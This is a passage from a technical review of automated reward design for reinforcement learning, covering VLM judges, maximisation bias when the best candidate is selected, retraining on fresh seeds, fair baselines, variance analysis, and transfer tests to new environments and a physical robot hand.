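| LEARN-Opt | Generated measures | Only with human-defined measures |
| Text2Reward | The researchers | No independent users |
| Eureka with comments | A person | Twenty people compared the final videos |

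*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* has the most direct check of a VLM. The researchers took 100 pairs of agents from ten rounds of the search. Ten people familiar with the game each watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs and chose the better agent in each pair, without knowing the VLM's choices. At least two people labelled every pair.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 78.5% |
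| VLM with people, using video and game data | 74.1% |
| VLM with people, using game data only | 71.5% |
| VLM with people, using video only | 63.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement. With video and game data, the VLM agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with one another, and with only 100 pairs the difference could be chance. It did much worse with video alone, even though people had only the video. Most of the useful information seems to have come from the game data. People disagreed with one another on roughly one pair in five, so even a VLM that matched one person perfectly would sometimes disagree with another.

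The video-only result is a reason for caution about RDA's alignment rating, because that rating also came from GPT-4.1 working from images alone. The tasks differ, though, and a crouching humanoid may be easier to assess than a racing car. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used one model to guide the search and another for the final ratings, but both models could still make the same mistakes. Rating each video four times reduces random variation but cannot correct a consistent mistake. An alignment of 1.00 on the basketball task means that practically all 60 ratings were the top mark, even though the policies never succeeded.

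Numerical data can also mislead a judge if it comes from the reward under review. GPT-5 used the hand-contact reward as evidence of whether the humanoid was touching the box, although the revised version of that reward measured only how close its hands were to the box. The Gran Turismo data came from the game itself, so an error in the reward code could not distort it. Giving the VLM the simulator's own record of which body parts touched the box would provide a similar safeguard for the package task.

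Both RDA and the Gran Turismo system train the agent on reward code and use the judge only to compare finished policies, so the agent cannot learn step by step which behaviour the judge overrates. The search can still select such behaviour, because it keeps the policy with the highest rating. A policy is more likely to win because the judge overrated it when there are more candidates, and an RDA search on a humanoid task chooses among 40.

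A smaller or cheaper VLM can make much worse judgements, like the chance-level labels that Müller and Kudenko got on two robot tasks. Using the labels as a potential limited the harm there, but this protection is absent when a VLM's judgements determine which reward to keep. Before relying on a VLM, a designer can have at least two people label a sample of recordings from the task and check whether the VLM's labels match theirs about as often as their labels match each other. The sample should include recordings of policies that look right but fail the task, because GPT-4.1 seems to have misjudged such policies in basketball.

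## Testing the reward that was chosen

The winning reward's score in the search probably overstates how good the reward is, whether a task score, a person or a VLM picked it. To find out how well it works, a designer has to train new agents on it, measure them on the task alone, and compare them with agents that had the same resources but no generated reward.

### Why the winning score is too high

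A candidate's score depends partly on the reward and partly on luck, such as the agent's random starting parameters and its early experience. A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so it favours lucky ones.

Suppose agents trained on any of 16 candidate rewards succeed 50% of the time on average. Each reward gets one training run, which measures its success rate with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring reward therefore appears to succeed about 68% of the time, 18 points above its true rate, and a new training run would be expected to give 50%. With 80 equally good candidates the gap would be about 24 points, and with 400 about 30.

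*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this maximisation bias. It points out that researchers can report ever higher performance for the same algorithm by testing more settings.

Real candidates differ in quality, and the more they differ, the smaller the bias. If the true success rates of the 16 rewards also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner looks about 12 points too good. If their standard deviation is 30 points, it looks only about 6 points too good. Training four times on each candidate would halve the standard error and the bias, but would take 64 runs instead of 16.

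Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same problem in searches over another kind of program written by language models. These programs make a series of calls to a small language model to answer questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. The searches scored each program on only three attempts at the question set and kept the best. When Gideoni and colleagues rescored the winning programs on the same questions with ten attempts, accuracy was lower. Random sampling had seemed to beat a more complex search called ShinkaEvolve, but the new scores showed no clear difference.

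Their remedy is to score every program with a few attempts, then rescore the best fifth with more attempts before choosing one. They estimate that this takes half as much computation as using more attempts for every program. The program chosen this way did better on new questions than every program chosen without rescoring. The equivalent in a reward search would be to retrain several times with each of the best three of 16 candidates before picking one.

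### Retraining on fresh seeds

The usual way to remove the bias is to train new agents on the chosen reward, using seeds that the search never used, and to base the reported score only on those runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends separating seeds in the same way when tuning training settings, because the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to find them.

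In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed this approach for a robot hand that rotates objects. Five language models wrote the rewards, and each candidate got a training run of 150 million steps, less than 2% of the full length. For each combination of language model and prompt, the researchers picked the best of 100 rewards and trained on it five more times from scratch, for 8 billion steps each. With the reward from Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best policy made 5.48 rotations per episode and the average policy 5.29, compared with 4.92 and 4.73 for a human-designed reward. A single lucky run cannot explain the difference, because the average policy trained on the generated reward did better than the best policy trained on the human-designed one.

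The new agents train on the chosen reward but should be evaluated without it. On DoorKey, the designer would run each finished policy on new episodes and count how often it reaches the goal. With 100 episodes, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Running more episodes would measure that policy more precisely, but the designer would need more training runs to find out whether the reward would produce an equally good policy again.

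Fresh seeds give a fair estimate for one reward, but they don't show how well the search method works. The search may have picked a mediocre candidate, and a narrow confidence interval around its score would not reveal this. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests repeating the selection many times on resampled data. If each candidate has ten runs, a program draws ten runs with replacement for each candidate, averages their scores and picks the candidate with the best average. Repeating this process shows how much the winning score varies. The procedure accounts for luck in training but not for luck in what the language model writes, so a claim about a reward-design method requires several complete searches, like the ten that the Gran Turismo researchers ran.

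### Eureka's maximum over checkpoints

Ma and colleagues did five final training runs for each Eureka reward. In each run, they measured the agent's task score at ten evenly spaced checkpoints and took the highest, then averaged the five maximums. They did the same for every method they compared.

The new runs remove the bias from the search, but taking the maximum score across checkpoints adds a smaller bias of the same kind. If a policy has stopped improving and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest of ten scores is on average about 4.6 points too high. Using ten checkpoints for every method makes the comparison fairer, but a reward that makes training unstable still gains more from taking the maximum than one that gives steady results.

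The maximum also doesn't show whether the agent later loses a skill. In RHyVE's cabinet-opening experiment, for example, agents trained only on the task-like reward had lost most of their peak success by the end of training. The peak is still useful to a designer who saves policies throughout training, because they can use the best one. They should then test that policy on new episodes, because its high score may have been luck. Instead of the maximum, Wang and colleagues use the average over the last 100 training episodes, which would reveal a late collapse.

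### Baselines with the same budget

The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The generated reward helps | The task's own reward, with the search's episodes added to its training |
| The language model can replace a reward engineer | A human-designed dense reward, with a similar number of attempts at tuning |
| The reward's knowledge of the task matters | An exploration bonus with a tuned strength |
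| The search method is effective | Independent first attempts with the same prompt and number of training runs |

Diagnostic refinement could use 4,500 episodes on each MiniGrid task and 1,600 on Hopper, so Wang and colleagues also trained agents without shaping for the same number of episodes.

| Task | No shaping, standard training | No shaping, extended training | Refined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
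| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 12.9% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 0.3% | 24.3% |
| Hopper (average return) | 453 | 882 | 525 and 472 |

The extra episodes barely helped on the three MiniGrid tasks, so they cannot explain the improvement there. On Hopper, the agents without a generated reward did much better than those with a refined reward, whether the refinement used the original warnings or the later version based on return trends.

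The Hopper result shows that a designer with 1,600 episodes would have done better to use them all for training. It does not show that the refined rewards were worse than the default, because the final agents trained on the refined rewards had only 1,000 episodes and might also have reached much higher returns after 1,600.

Few studies of reward search apply this control to the human-designed reward. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave ORSO ten times as much training as the human-designed reward that it matched on average. Longer training might not have improved the human-designed reward's results much, and the budget excludes the experts' design work. But the comparison shows what ORSO can achieve with more computation, and provides little evidence about which reward is better with the same amount.

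### Tuning the baselines

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time improving it, which can bias comparisons against the baselines. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this risk with DQN, a common value-learning algorithm, on Lunar Lander. A new algorithm looked much better than DQN when DQN used default settings chosen for another environment, but DQN improved greatly after retuning. The paper recommends testing at least as many settings for each baseline as for the new method, and giving the baselines a small advantage if an exactly fair comparison is impossible.

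The human-designed rewards in the Eureka and ORSO studies had the advantage of PPO settings that suited them, but the weights in those rewards stayed fixed. A designer could spend part of the search budget adjusting these weights, keep the best version, and test it on fresh seeds, just as the generated reward is tested.

Exploration bonuses also need tuning. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another, whose parameters stay at their random starting values. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations, so the prediction error can serve as a bonus for exploring. A coefficient, c, sets the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues used c = 0.1 in their main comparison, then tested three values on the DoorKey tasks with 10 seeds each:

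| Coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |

The exploration bonus seems to ruin learning on DoorKey-5×5 at c = 0.1, but at c = 0.01 agents learn the task as well as they do without a bonus. None of the three values of c helped on DoorKey-8×8, which supports the claim that agents there need information about the task.

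Wang and colleagues did not tune the bonus on the other 11 tasks, so a poor result there may only reflect a poorly chosen coefficient. With c = 0.1, success on FourRooms was 6.1%, compared with 27.2% without a bonus. On Hopper, though, even the untuned bonus gave an average return of 549, higher than with any generated reward in the study.

A new search method should also be compared with a simple baseline. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A slightly more elaborate baseline, which shows the language model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, matched or beat it on six.

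Search methods being compared should use the same prompt, because otherwise a designer could credit a method for gains that came from hints in its prompt. For example, ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached a previously published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that left out most of the hints.

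### Separating the reward from the seed

When results vary, a designer needs to know whether the rewards differ or whether training is unreliable. The experiment in which Wang and colleagues combined five generated rewards with five training seeds addresses this on four tasks. The analysis treats each of the 25 results as

result = overall average + effect of the reward + effect of the seed + remainder

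The remainder includes any other randomness and cases where a reward works well only with certain seeds, and one run per combination is not enough to separate the two.

The five rewards' averages would differ slightly by chance even if the rewards were equally good, so the analysis subtracts the variation expected from the remainder. It estimates the variance due to the reward as

(M_reward − M_remainder) / 5

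where M_reward is five times the variance of the rewards' averages, and M_remainder is the variance of the remainder. Negative estimates become zero. The same calculation gives the variance due to the seed.

| Task | Reward (95% interval) | Seed (95% interval) | Remainder (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
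| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward is clearly the largest source of variation. With only five rewards and five seeds, the estimates for the other three tasks are too uncertain to rank the sources. They suggest only that a better reward may make less difference on Hopper than on DoorKey.

A design with fewer training runs trains agents on one reward with ten seeds and on ten rewards with one seed. On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds and 47.5 points between rewards. Ten success rates would have a standard deviation of 0.3 points if nine were identical and the tenth differed by one point. Such small variation can occur when a reward works almost every time or almost never. A mediocre reward might give much more varied results, so the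 findings from this design depend heavily on which reward the researcher tests with ten seeds.

### How many rewards and seeds to test

Suppose a designer has ten training runs to estimate how well a prompt works on DoorKey-8×8. With ten rewards and one run each, the average success rate has a standard error of about 15 points, based on the spread of results from the first generated rewards. With two rewards and five runs each, the standard error is about 33 points, because repeating runs adds little information about how other rewards from the same prompt would perform. On Hopper, the two plans are estimated to be almost equally precise. Testing more rewards is therefore the safer plan for evaluating a prompt or search method.

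To test one finished reward, all the runs should go to that reward and its baselines. The number needed depends on how much the results vary and how small a difference matters. On Hopper, the first generated rewards gave an average return of 485 after 1,000 episodes, compared with 453 for the default reward, both with standard deviations of about 100. With 10 runs each, the difference of 32 has a standard error of about 46. Reducing the standard error to 16, half the difference, would take about 80 runs for each condition.

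Testing both rewards on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, because the designer can compare the results seed by seed. This should help on a task like Hopper if the seed does account for 30% of the variation, but it would probably make little difference on DoorKey-8×8.

Five runs are rarely enough for a strong claim, and even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven, according to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) measured how often small studies reach the wrong conclusion in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran four algorithms 250 times with each group of settings on six simple tasks, then simulated 10,000 smaller studies by drawing from those runs. With three runs per setting, 7% to 54% of the simulated studies ranked the algorithms incorrectly, depending on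 the task. With 30 runs, the error rate was still 22% on one task. With 100, it was at most 1%.

An average can also hide two very different outcomes. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 70% of DQN's runs on Cartpole had a return near 20 and about 30% had one near 250. The average was about 89, but hardly any run had a return close to that. In a study with three runs, there would be a 34% chance that all three failed, with returns near 20. Results with generated rewards for DoorKey-8×8 vary in a similar way, so a designer should report every run or at least the number that failed.

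Which reward is better can also depend on how many times the designer can train. Suppose one reward always produces a policy with a 20% success rate, while another produces a 12% policy in nine runs out of ten and a 100% policy in the tenth. The second reward has a slightly higher average, 20.8%. A designer who can train only once should still choose the first, but one who can train ten times and keep the best policy would do better with the second.

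### Changing the conditions

Retraining with new random seeds tests a reward under the same conditions the search used to select it. Since a reward can overfit to one learning algorithm, the designer should also train a second algorithm on it, leaving the reward code unchanged. If performance drops, training the second algorithm on a human-designed reward can help to find the cause. If both rewards fail, the algorithm's settings are probably at fault.

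Changing the environment can expose assumptions in the reward code. One revision of the DoorKey reward gave a bonus for reaching a new furthest x-coordinate, which helps when the door and goal are to the agent's right. In a mirrored room, the same bonus would draw the agent away from them. Training new agents in both rooms would reveal the problem, even if all the original seeds gave good results.

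The designer can run such a test by putting the finished policy in the changed environment, which tests the policy, or by training a new agent there on the same reward, which tests the reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) does the latter with a reward learned from data. The reward came from Lunar Lander without wind, and a new agent trained on it in random wind also performed well. Designers could test a generated reward the same way, using agents trained in the wind on the task's own reward as a baseline.

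For a robot, the most important test is on the physical machine. Field and colleagues first trained policies in simulation with access to the object's exact position and speed. They then trained a second policy to imitate each one using only touch and joint sensors. They tested these second policies on objects with new shapes in simulation, then on a real hand with ten household objects, three rotation axes, and the palm facing up or down. Each episode lasted 30 seconds unless the hand lost control of the object sooner.

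| Source of the reward | Rotations, new shapes in simulation | Seconds, new shapes in simulation | Rotations, physical hand | Seconds, physical hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 2.44 | 25.1 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.62 | 22.5 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.68 | 21.3 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.47 | 23.4 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three generated rewards led to more rotations than the human-designed one, both in simulation and on the real hand. The policy trained on the human-designed reward was the most stable in simulation, where it kept control for longest, but the least stable on the real hand. Among the generated rewards, DeepSeek-R1's led to the fewest rotations in simulation but the most on the real hand.

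Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies became sensitive to small changes in contact. In simulation, where touch signals are abrupt, this sometimes caused failures. The smoother signals from real sensors may have let the hand detect a slipping object in time to regrip it. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

The hardware comparison used only one trained policy for each reward, so the differences could partly reflect lucky training runs. The policy trained with DeepSeek-R1's reward made more rotations than the one trained with the human-designed reward in four of the six combinations of axis and palm direction, and most of its advantage came from two of them. Testing two or three policies per reward would show whether the ranking depends on the reward, although a person has to replace dropped objects during each trial.

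### A checklist

1. Before the search, choose the task score and baselines, and reserve seeds for the final test.
2. Record all the training that the search uses, including runs on rejected candidates.
3. Retrain on the best few candidates before choosing one.
4. Train new agents on the chosen reward with the reserved seeds, using more than five if the results vary.
5. Measure the finished policies on new episodes by task score alone, and watch some recordings for faults that the score misses.
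6. Give the unshaped agent and the other baselines the same total budget, including some for tuning.
7. Train on the unchanged reward with another algorithm and in an altered environment, and test several policies on the real system if there is one.
8. Report every final run, including failures, and repeat the whole search before making claims about the method.
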